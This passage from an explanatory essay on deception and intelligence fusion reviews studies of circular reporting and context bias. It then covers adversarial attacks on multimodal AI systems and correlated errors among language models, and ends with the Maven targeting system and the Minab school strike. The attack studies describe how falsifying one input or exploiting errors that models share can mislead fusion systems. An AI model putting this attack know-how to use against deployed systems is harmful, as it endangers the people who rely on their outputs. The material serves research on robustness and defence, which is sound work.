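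Heuer thought that a double agent's reports could likewise keep their influence after the target learned who controlled the agent. An officer can always argue that the information was true anyway, or doubt the evidence against the agent. Heuer cites a case in which the British tried to discredit one of their own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe that the agent was disloyal, however obvious the British made it. A warning attached to a false report, like the one missing in the Iraqi case, is necessary but may not be enough. Analysts may also need to redo the estimate without the report.

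### Reports with one origin

Circular reporting would do less damage if people gave less weight to multiple reports that came from one source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 240 Americans recruited online read invented articles about Japan's economy. Two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one group and the same expert in the other. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

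The table shows how much higher the ratings were than in the third group, for this experiment and three others of the same size.

| Material | Four different sources | One source, four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| The Japanese articles, after participants identified the sources | 14 points | 11 points |
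| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

A reader who gave no weight to repetition would score zero in the last column. For the economic questions, participants gave repeated claims almost as much weight as independent ones, although most could remember which sources the articles had cited.

In another experiment, the researchers first asked participants whether agreement was more believable when it came from different sources or from a single source. Half chose different sources, 16% chose a single source and 33% saw no difference. Even among those who chose different sources, ratings did not differ significantly, at 20 points for different sources and 14 for a single source. But each group included only about 40 of these participants, too few to rule out a real gap of six points.

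Participants did much better with the bear example, perhaps because it was obvious that four articles quoting one witness added nothing to what the witness saw. A report of lorries on a road is similar to that example, while a forecast of what a government will do is closer to the example about the economy. The error may therefore be most serious for reports about intentions, for which an intelligence service often has only human sources.

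Another possible explanation is that participants doubted that the "different" sources were independent, since two economists with different names may rely on the same statistics. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested this in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021). According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), they first reproduced the illusion, then reduced it by telling participants that the sources had used different data and methods. They next showed 200 people invented posts about election polls, and later ran a similar experiment with 365 more. When it was clear that the pollsters had gathered their data separately, people gave more weight to several polls than to one poll repeated, though they still gave the repeated poll some weight.

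An intelligence report should therefore say that its sources are different people and explain how each one got their information. That would help against accidental circular reporting, but less against a deceiver, who can invent the explanations too, as Garbo's controllers did.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, had each participant judge 60 claims to measure individual differences. Only about a third responded to whether the sources were independent. Of these, three quarters found independent sources more convincing, and the rest found a shared source more convincing. So only about one participant in four adjusted in the way a defender against deception would want. The journal version, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, likewise reports that most of its 78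 participants were insensitive to independence. *Social influence and informational independence* found no sensitivity in a separate study of 200 people.

Finding a shared source more convincing can be reasonable. If four journalists each check an expert's record and choose to quote that expert, their choice is some evidence of the expert's quality. An intelligence analyst can make the same inference only if the people passing on a report had a way to check it.

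Repeating the same source also seems to lose its effect after the first few times. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten posts supporting one side of an argument about genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, confidence kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave a similar result. The two experiments, which had 278 participants after exclusions, suggest that a deceiver gains most from the first few repetitions and then needs a second source that seems independent to raise confidence further.

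Attempts to replicate the original finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt, a student project published in 2023, which failed. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes reproduced the effect and then found a way to reduce it. People probably give too little weight to the independence of sources in many situations, but the size of the error depends heavily on the subject and on what they know about the sources.

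### Judging evidence without the context

These experiments concern people who combine finished reports, but separate processing also assumes that outside information can change how an expert reads raw evidence. The best-known test of that assumption used fingerprints. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) arranged for five experienced examiners to receive, during their normal work, a pair of prints that each had judged to be a match about five years earlier. None of them recognised the pair. A colleague told each examiner that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

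Only one of the five examiners still called the prints a match. Three said there was no match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The prints had not changed, so either the story affected the judgments or the examiners were unreliable even without it.

The study could not separate these explanations because it had no comparison group. A second study by Dror and Charlton that year had one. Six examiners re-judged eight pairs each, half with misleading context and half without. They changed four of 24 decisions with the context and two of 24 without it. That difference is too small to rule out chance, and the two changes made without the context show that some of the inconsistency has another cause. The five examiners in the first study had also received an unusually strong hint, a story that practically told them the answer.

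Dror and Greg Hampikian found similar evidence in a 2011 DNA study. They gave 17 examiners a mixed sample from a real rape case without telling them about the case. The original laboratory, which knew that one suspect had accused another, had concluded that the accused man could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four could not decide. Differences in laboratory rules may explain part of the gap, because the 17 did not work for the original laboratory.

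Forensic scientists developed a procedure called sequential unmasking to prevent this kind of influence. An examiner first studies the evidence from the crime scene and records what it shows, and only afterward sees the suspect's sample. Other relevant facts follow in a fixed order. Later versions allow the examiner to revise the first judgment but require a record of the change. Most of the evidence for the procedure comes from studies like these, which show the harm that context can do but do not compare examiners who follow the whole procedure with examiners who don't.

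An intelligence service could have an interpreter describe the wall in a satellite image before hearing an informant's account of lorries driving through it. The people who aim the camera still need that account, because without it they may photograph the wrong place.

An interpreter who has to commit in writing to a reading of a poor photograph may be influenced by that reading when looking at the next one. Heuer cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter in which people who first saw a badly blurred picture had trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. Giving the later photograph to a second interpreter would avoid this influence but require more staff.

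Warnings are a poor substitute for such procedures. People usually adjust an initial estimate too little, and Heuer notes that in one experiment participants still did so after they had seen their error and tried to correct it. He suggested rethinking a problem from scratch, but admitted that no experiment had shown that people can do this. An analyst who has never seen the earlier estimate does not have to disregard it. This is a strong argument for separate processing, and it comes from the same research that Heuer used to play down the importance of collection.

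### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's own remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses, which he developed for a 1984 course on detecting deception, according to Intel Today's *CIA Dr Richards J. Heuer* (2017). Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a table and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They give little weight to items that fit every explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

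Here is the method applied to the earlier river example, including the railway clerk's report.

| Evidence | Real division | One deceiver | Honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports armour | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Intercepts suggest armour | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Photographs show armour | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Railway clerk reports none | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
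| Items against | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The table is useful because an analyst who considers only the first column may take the three agreeing reports as proof.

But the count favours deception however unlikely deception was to begin with. In the earlier Bayesian example, if the initial chance that one deceiver was behind all the reports was 1%, deception was only 14% likely after the clerk's silence, and the army was 75% likely to be real. Heuer warned that people can make almost any evidence fit a deception, so there will rarely be much evidence against this explanation. In November 1977, for example, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably cover for an Egyptian attack. Analysts using the method are supposed to compare the scores with their own judgment of how likely each explanation is, but the method has no rule for combining the two.

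Experiments on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced the tendency to favour a first explanation, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 working intelligence analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. Those trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that the method reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

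Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported a more promising result in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then combined several analysts' answers. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%. Combining answers works best when the analysts make different mistakes, which is a reason to have them reach their answers separately.

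Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser, of the American research organisation MITRE, adapted Heuer's method in *Midway Revisited* (2004). They used Bayesian networks, which calculate how each observation changes the probability of each explanation, including deception. This addresses the main weakness of counting inconsistencies, because analysts have to estimate how likely deception is before they consider the evidence. Their demonstration on the 1942 Battle of Midway shows that analysts could do the calculation, though only with hindsight.

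### Working analysts and real deceivers

Few of these studies tested intelligence analysts, and none of the experiments gave participants an opponent who could adapt to them.

| Work | Participants | False information |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic | 8 expert handicappers | None |
| Oskamp | 32 psychologists | None |
| Yousif and colleagues | 1,200 online volunteers | Articles invented by the researchers |
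| Connor Desai and colleagues | 278 volunteers, nearly all online | Posts invented by the researchers |
| Dror, Charlton and Péron | 5 working fingerprint examiners | A false story about genuine prints |
| Dhami, Belton and Mandel | 50 working intelligence analysts | No deceiver |
| Stech and Elsaesser | None, a historical case | A real wartime deception |

Heuer repeated several of the older experiments in training courses for intelligence analysts and said that they worked, but these were informal demonstrations and he did not publish the results. Professional analysts may be better than online volunteers at tracing a report to its origin, since that is part of their job. But an intelligent opponent would choose a story the analysts already found likely and supply sources for it that looked independent. An experiment with invented articles probably understates that problem.

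### Heuer and Jones

The experiments on extra information did not test Jones's view that different physical methods expose a counterfeit, although Heuer's conclusion seems to contradict it. Jones wanted a different kind of measurement, while Slovic's handicappers got more facts from the same kind of racing chart, starting with those they thought most useful. Nobody had falsified the first five facts, so the next 35 could not expose a fake.

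Heuer's own distinction between two kinds of analysis helps explain the disagreement. When analysts share a good method, as they do for assessing whether a division is ready for combat, their accuracy depends mainly on the data. When they have to guess a government's intentions, it depends at least as much on their assumptions. Jones's advice works well for checking whether a tank is real, because that depends mainly on data. But what the tanks are for is a question about intentions, and another sensor may only make analysts more confident in what they already believe.

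Heuer's strongest objection to Jones is that analysts can explain away any flaw in a deception that a sensor reveals. Greater suspicion doesn't solve this, because an analyst who distrusts everything has to fall back on prior beliefs and will tend to dismiss reports that conflict with them. If the deceiver's story matches those beliefs, the analyst will tend to dismiss the true reports.

If a channel the deceiver does not control picks up a discrepancy 30% of the time, and analysts give it enough weight 30% of the time, the service detects 9% of deceptions. Raising either figure to 60% doubles the detection rate to 18%. Heuer's advice is therefore right for a service that already receives revealing reports but dismisses them, as American intelligence did with the doubts about Curveball. It would have helped the Germans little in 1944, because they had hardly any contrary evidence to weigh.

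## Experiments with machine fusion and language models

In early experiments, two accurate inputs to a machine-learning system usually did not outweigh one false input. One might expect them to, because the system has no theory about the enemy to defend, whereas human analysts often explain away a report that doesn't fit the rest.

### One false input among three

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, on three tasks with three inputs each. One network identified the action in a kitchen video from the picture, the motion and the sound. Another detected cars, pedestrians and cyclists in street scenes from a camera image, a laser depth map and a second depth map calculated from a pair of camera images. The third used a film reviewer's words, voice and face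 to classify whether the review was positive.

The researchers then altered one input and left the other two correct. They chose small changes that would cause as much error as possible, so the results are close to the worst case. The attacks did not change the fusion system itself.

| Task | No attack | Standard system, one false input | With the defence, one false input | False input left out |
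|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming kitchen actions | 30% | 0% | 17–22% | 22–26% |
| Finding cars | 94 | 2–14 | 85–90 | 90–93 |
| Judging film reviews | 80% | 40–57% | 66–73% | 70–79% |

The ranges cover the three choices of false input. The score for cars is average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding cars and penalises false detections. Guessing would score 50% on the reviews, so the standard system did worse than guessing when the words were false.

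The standard system merged the inputs inside one network. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate network on each input and averaged the results, which is closer to giving each stream its own analyst. Action recognition again fell to zero. One extreme score can outweigh all the others in an average. If two networks give "tank" a score of 3 and the third gives it −12, the average is −2, although two of the three favour a tank. Processing the inputs separately therefore gives little protection if the results are then averaged.

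The defence adds a network that looks for an input inconsistent with the others. It compares the features of the three inputs, which are numerical descriptions of what each contains, and estimates the probability that each input is false and the probability that none is. The system also has four small fusion networks. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses all three. The probabilities determine the weight each fusion network gets, so if the audio seems inconsistent, the network that leaves out audio gets the most weight.

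The last column of the table shows how well a system did when the researchers left out the false input, which requires knowing which input is false. The defence came fairly close to that result, even though the attacks used full knowledge of how it worked. When no input was false, the defence lowered scores only a little, for example from 94 to 91 for cars.

But the researchers altered the data digitally, one input at a time. Two of the three street-scene inputs came from cameras, so a painted decoy in a real street could corrupt both at once, leaving the laser data in the minority.

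### Attacks through the camera

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studied self-driving systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. LiDAR contributes more to these systems' accuracy, so an attack on the camera alone should do limited damage. In most tests, the researchers edited existing photographs to show how a pattern on the road or an object would look to the camera, and left the laser data unchanged.

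A pattern on the road had almost no effect on four of the six systems, but the average precision of the other two fell from 0.82 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.55. A pattern on a particular object worked against all six, and the average detection score for that object fell from 0.73 to 0.16, although the laser still showed something solid there. A system with only a camera lost 90% of its score, compared with 79% for the fusion systems, so adding the laser helped a little. In a partly physical test, which combined new photographs with laser data from an existing collection, the score for three pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

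Research since then has found that the damage depends heavily on which input is attacked. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. Even moderate interference with the camera severely reduced performance, while false radar data did much less harm. Most of the camera attacks were forms of blur, so they resembled jamming more than decoys.

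Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to designs that rely on the detailed camera image and filter the much sparser radar data. The difference therefore does not show that radar is a safe channel. A system that barely reacts to false radar data probably can't make much use of true radar data when the camera fails.

*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) also found that some inputs are much more vulnerable than others, and that attacks work better when they concentrate on those inputs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that training a system to resist attacks on one input can make it more vulnerable to attacks on the others, so strengthening only the weakest input can backfire. The survey also describes MMCert, the first defence for multi-input systems to come with a mathematical guarantee.

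### Why a system may learn to rely on one input

A neural network starts with random settings, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce its errors. Suppose the network receives camera and radar data, and the camera data is easier to learn from. The part that processes camera images soon gets most examples right. Few errors then remain for training to correct, so the part that processes radar data stays poor. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes this as a structural result of training every part against one shared measure of error.

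*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) measured the imbalance by how much accuracy a system gains from each input when it already has the other. If a system scores 90% with the camera, 80% with the radar and 91% with both, adding the camera to the radar gains 11 points, while adding the radar to the camera gains only one. The paper found such imbalances consistently across several tasks and network designs. *Modality Competition* (2022) proved that, in the networks it analysed, chance differences at the start of training can determine which input the network learns to use, leaving the other unused.

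An input might also add little because it contains little useful information. Researchers can check for this by training a network on the weaker input alone. *AIM* (2025) did this with sound and pictures. The sound part performed about as well after joint training as after training alone, but the picture part performed much worse after joint training. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) found the same pattern with colour and depth images. It also found that interference early in training did lasting damage, so engineers may not be able to repair an imbalance later.

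Language models that accept sound and video can show a similar bias. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (2026) compared the mistakes two such models made when given faces, voices, or both. Their mistakes with both closely resembled their mistakes with faces alone, which suggests that the voices had little influence.

A military fusion system could learn this habit from ordinary data. If satellite images gave the right answer in nearly all the training examples, the system would probably learn little from agents' reports. It would score well on similar examples, but if an enemy used decoys to fool the satellites, the system would give little weight to the agents' reports that could expose the decoys.

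### Early and late fusion

Early fusion combines the raw data before interpreting any of it. Mid-level fusion extracts features from each input and then merges the features. Late fusion keeps the inputs separate until each has produced, or nearly produced, a result.

Late fusion is the closest of these to separate processing. If the camera network detects a tank and the heat network does not, operators can see the disagreement and investigate it. Early fusion never produces a separate answer for each sensor, so there is no difference to record.

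Many systems that researchers call late fusion still train all their parts together and can develop the same reliance on one input. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025) cites research suggesting that late and mid-level fusion can make this reliance permanent by prolonging the period in which the system learns from only one input. A designer who wants independent readings has to train the parts separately as well as keep them apart.

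*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) measured the benefit of training networks separately. In an artificial image-recognition task, one input had half of the original training data and the other had between 5% and 50%. A jointly trained late-fusion network beat the stronger input alone only when the two inputs were nearly balanced, and then only slightly. Groups of separately trained networks did better at every level, but when the second input was very weak, the best group left it out. An intelligence service would have to be careful about dropping a weak input in this way, because an input that normally adds nothing may be the one the deceiver has overlooked.

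That comparison involved no attacker. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) tested early and late fusion under attack, using two kinds of chart drawn from the same financial data. When the attack altered only the price chart, a small network's performance score fell by 0.21 with early fusion and 0.15 with late fusion. Both designs were weak even before the attack, with scores of only about 0.1. A larger network did very badly with either design. The study concludes that late fusion helps mainly when the attacker can't manipulate both inputs.

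*Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why late fusion's protection varies. The smallest disturbance that could change the combined answer grows with the margin by which each input favours the correct answer. Two accurate channels with low confidence may therefore fail to outweigh a false one with high confidence.

Keeping separate results is also not always the best way to find a false input. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of their odd-one-out network, one that used the features of each input and one that used mainly the separate final results. The table shows how often each was right when all the inputs were sound and when one was false. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

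| Task | Features, all sound | Features, one false | Final results, all sound | Final results, one false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 67% | 73–89% | 56% | 41–55% |
| Street scenes | 96% | 94–98% | 92% | 87–94% |
| Film reviews | 95% | 86–95% | 80% | 79–90% |

Features worked better on all three tasks, probably because they contain context that a final result leaves out. An intelligence service that processes its streams separately should therefore keep the details behind each conclusion and compare those too.

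The table also shows that the network raised false alarms in a third of the kitchen videos that had no false input. Yang and colleagues explain that the sound, motion and picture of a kitchen overlap less than three views of the same street, so the inputs often seem not to match even when none is false. If one video in 100 contained a false input and the network caught 80% of them, only about one alarm in 42 would be genuine. For the street scenes, with 96% caught and 4% false alarms, about one alarm in five would be genuine at the same rate of false inputs.

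### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A service could also give several models the same material and compare their answers, much as it might ask several analysts. This helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Engineers had the same hope for ordinary software, that if several teams wrote a program to the same specification, the majority answer would override any single fault. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

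Across a million tests, six of the programs never failed and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Programmers who had never met made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The shared mistakes seemed to come from the difficulty of some parts of the problem rather than from similar training, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

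Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper's conclusion was fairly modest. It rejected independence for this one problem and warned that the method might be less reliable than theory predicted, but did not call the method useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. The study ran a million tests on 48 programs written to the original specification. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never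 failed, although any group with two faultless programs is bound to succeed.

Using different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

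### Comparing shared errors with chance

Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are usually right, so agreement alone is poor evidence of whether they share weaknesses. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-choice questions and each gets 900 right. The table gives invented results, with the numbers for independent models in brackets.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
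|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 870 (810) | 30 (90) |
| Model A wrong | 30 (90) | 70 (10) |

The models are both right or both wrong on 94% of the questions, but independent models with the same accuracy would reach 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain a measure called error consistency, which divides the extra agreement by the most there could be:

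(0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

A result of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models always succeed and fail together.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. That is a drawback here, because the commander can at least see that something is wrong if one model puts an imaginary army in the north and another puts it in the west. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts only identical answers as agreement. Suppose the models chose the same wrong answer on 42 of the 70 questions that both got wrong. They then gave identical answers to 912 questions. Independent models would do so on about 813, the 810 that both got right plus a third of the ten that both got wrong. CAPA is (0.912 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.53. If the models give a probability for each option, CAPA can use those as well.

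*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often the two models' answers match when both are wrong. In the example, they match on 42 of 70 such questions, or 60%, compared with 33% if each model picked one of the three wrong answers at random.

The 33% figure holds only if all wrong answers are equally likely. If one of them accounts for 70% of all mistakes and the other two for 15% each, two unconnected models will match about 54% of the time when both are wrong, so a 60% match rate is no longer remarkable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would match anyway.

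That correction helps show whether two models have a common origin. It is less useful to a commander who relies on both models, because they will be wrong together whatever the reason. A deceiver also tries to make one particular wrong answer plausible.

### How alike language models are

In one public set of test results covering 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One pair, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a direct relationship between them. A buyer who relied on developers' names would have counted the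 two models as separate sources.

Buying models from different developers helps only slightly. With other factors held constant, models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on the larger set and 2 points more often on the smaller one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Hard questions did not explain most of the trend, since similarity rose only slightly with difficulty.

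Forecasting is closer to an intelligence estimate than a multiple-choice test is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. It gives the usual figure for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, in which people did not answer the same questions.

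A standard formula shows what such a correlation costs. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, their average is worth as much as this many independent forecasts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With three models and a correlation of 0.77, the answer is about 1.2. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise the result above 1/*r*, or 1.3. The possibility of a deceiver placed a similar limit on agreeing reports in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

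A vote can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best model was right on 91%. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

Comparing models in pairs can also miss failures that affect all of them. Suppose three models each get four of eight questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on two. The pairwise figures would be the same whether all three were wrong together on one question or on two. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the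 rate predicted from pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

Multiple-choice tests may hide cases where every model would fail on the same question, because when many models guess, one is likely to be right by luck. When Chen removed the answer choices from a set of science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. The version without choices is closer to intelligence work, where questions rarely come with a list of possible answers.

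Other results suggest that the overlap depends on the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' successes and failures on everyday calculations, which leaves room for one model to correct another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between small models' errors on rough numerical estimates. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family than among unrelated ones. Using models from different developers may therefore help little if they were all trained on similar text.

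### Copied reports and plausible errors

Language models, like people, can mistake one source for several. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models that judged claims from sets of news reports, some of which were reworded copies. A program that looked for similar text never recognised an article that a language model had rewritten. Checking whether each report added any new names or quotations worked better. In one version of the experiment, this check reduced the share of false claims that the judge accepted because of reworded copies from 67% to 41%. In other versions, the share fell to 20% and 14%.

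The better test recognised only 17% of the ordinary articles that journalists had based on a shared source, and an attacker could weaken it by inventing details. It also could not detect sources that agreed on a story but wrote separate accounts, as Fortitude's agents did. The study recommends using evidence from outside the text, such as who owns each outlet and when each report appeared. Even removing every copy would not help a model that accepts a claim after one report.

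*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that telling a model to watch for copies can also make it give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy. A fusion system given this instruction might then discount the independent report that could have exposed a deception.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's errors more often when these matched answers they already considered likely. Tests that feed a model random wrong answers can therefore make it look safer than it is. People may be similar, since stories that matched the target's beliefs succeeded somewhat more often in the CIA's count of past deceptions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also found that stating where a message came from changed how much weight a model gave it, even when nothing in the conversation proved the claim.

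### Test questions and intelligence reports

The sensors on a car observe the same street at almost the same moment, but intelligence reports seldom match so closely. In 1962, sightings from Cuba often took weeks to reach Washington, so a photograph could differ from a refugee's report because the equipment had moved between the two observations. The kitchen videos, with their loosely related inputs and many false alarms, are probably a better guide to intelligence work than the street scenes.

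Yang and colleagues could also create as many false inputs as they needed to train their defence. An intelligence service has few confirmed deceptions to learn from, and a detector trained on those may not recognise a new method.

Studies measuring shared errors mostly gave every model the same question, whereas separate processing would give one model the photographs and another the intercepts. A fault in reading blurred images need not affect the reading of radio messages, so the studies may overstate how often the two models would fail together. Their estimates would be more reliable if both models started from the same wrong belief, for example that the enemy would never attack in winter.

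Nobody was trying to cause the errors that Kim, Goel and Chen measured. A deceiver could look for mistakes that many models share, and might be able to practise on a publicly available model before trying the deception on the enemy. Yang and colleagues found that an attack prepared on a network with one input could defeat the fusion system, even though the attacker did not know how the system combined its inputs or what the other inputs contained.

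## When the fusion system itself is wrong

In most of the experiments on machine fusion, researchers corrupted the data and left the fusion system unchanged. A fault inside the system is harder to notice because it can affect every stream at once. Such a fault also matters more as a military sends more of its analysis through one system.

### How much runs through Maven

The Maven Smart System has more than 100,000 users, and Croxton reported that it has already replaced several older systems. Harper reports that officials are extending it to every command and to the National Guard Bureau. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

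*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version of Maven used 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since. Analysts used to consult separate systems for drone video, radar and intercepts, and sometimes collected printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts all of this on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and the user can choose a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike in the same program.

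Human reporting passes through Maven too. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes a tool built during the Iran war by Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo. The tool selects and summarises the State Department cables likely to affect the command, so its political adviser no longer has to go through hundreds of pages. If the tool wrongly leaves out a cable, the adviser may never learn it existed.

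The older systems were only partly independent checks, because the same people often moved results from one to the next by hand. But a mistake in one did not automatically appear in the others, and a person copying a result might notice that it looked odd, though it is hard to know how often anyone did.

### What is public about Maven's errors

People review the labels that Maven's models produce. CSIS judges that this arrangement lets the military choose targets faster without losing rigour, but gives no error rate. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models tested then are too old for these figures to describe Maven today.

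Reviewing a label also doesn't count as separate processing, because the reviewer sees the yellow box before forming a view of the image, much as the fingerprint examiners heard a story before they looked at the prints. Showing reviewers a sample of images without the boxes would take little effort and measure how much the boxes influence them.

Outsiders can't work out Maven's error rate from the results of strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an attempt to do so by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. In the two years before Maven's image recognition reached Somalia in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the next two years it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, so deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. But President Trump had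 recently declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which changed the standard for approving strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't separate Maven's effect from that of the new standard.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. As of late September, the American military had not officially accepted responsibility, but the head of Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

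The Pentagon had still not published the findings of its inquiry by 23 October. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded them in July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from journalists and unnamed officials.

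Their accounts agree that the target information was old. The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and satellite images reviewed by NPR show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, using a tool that had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database.

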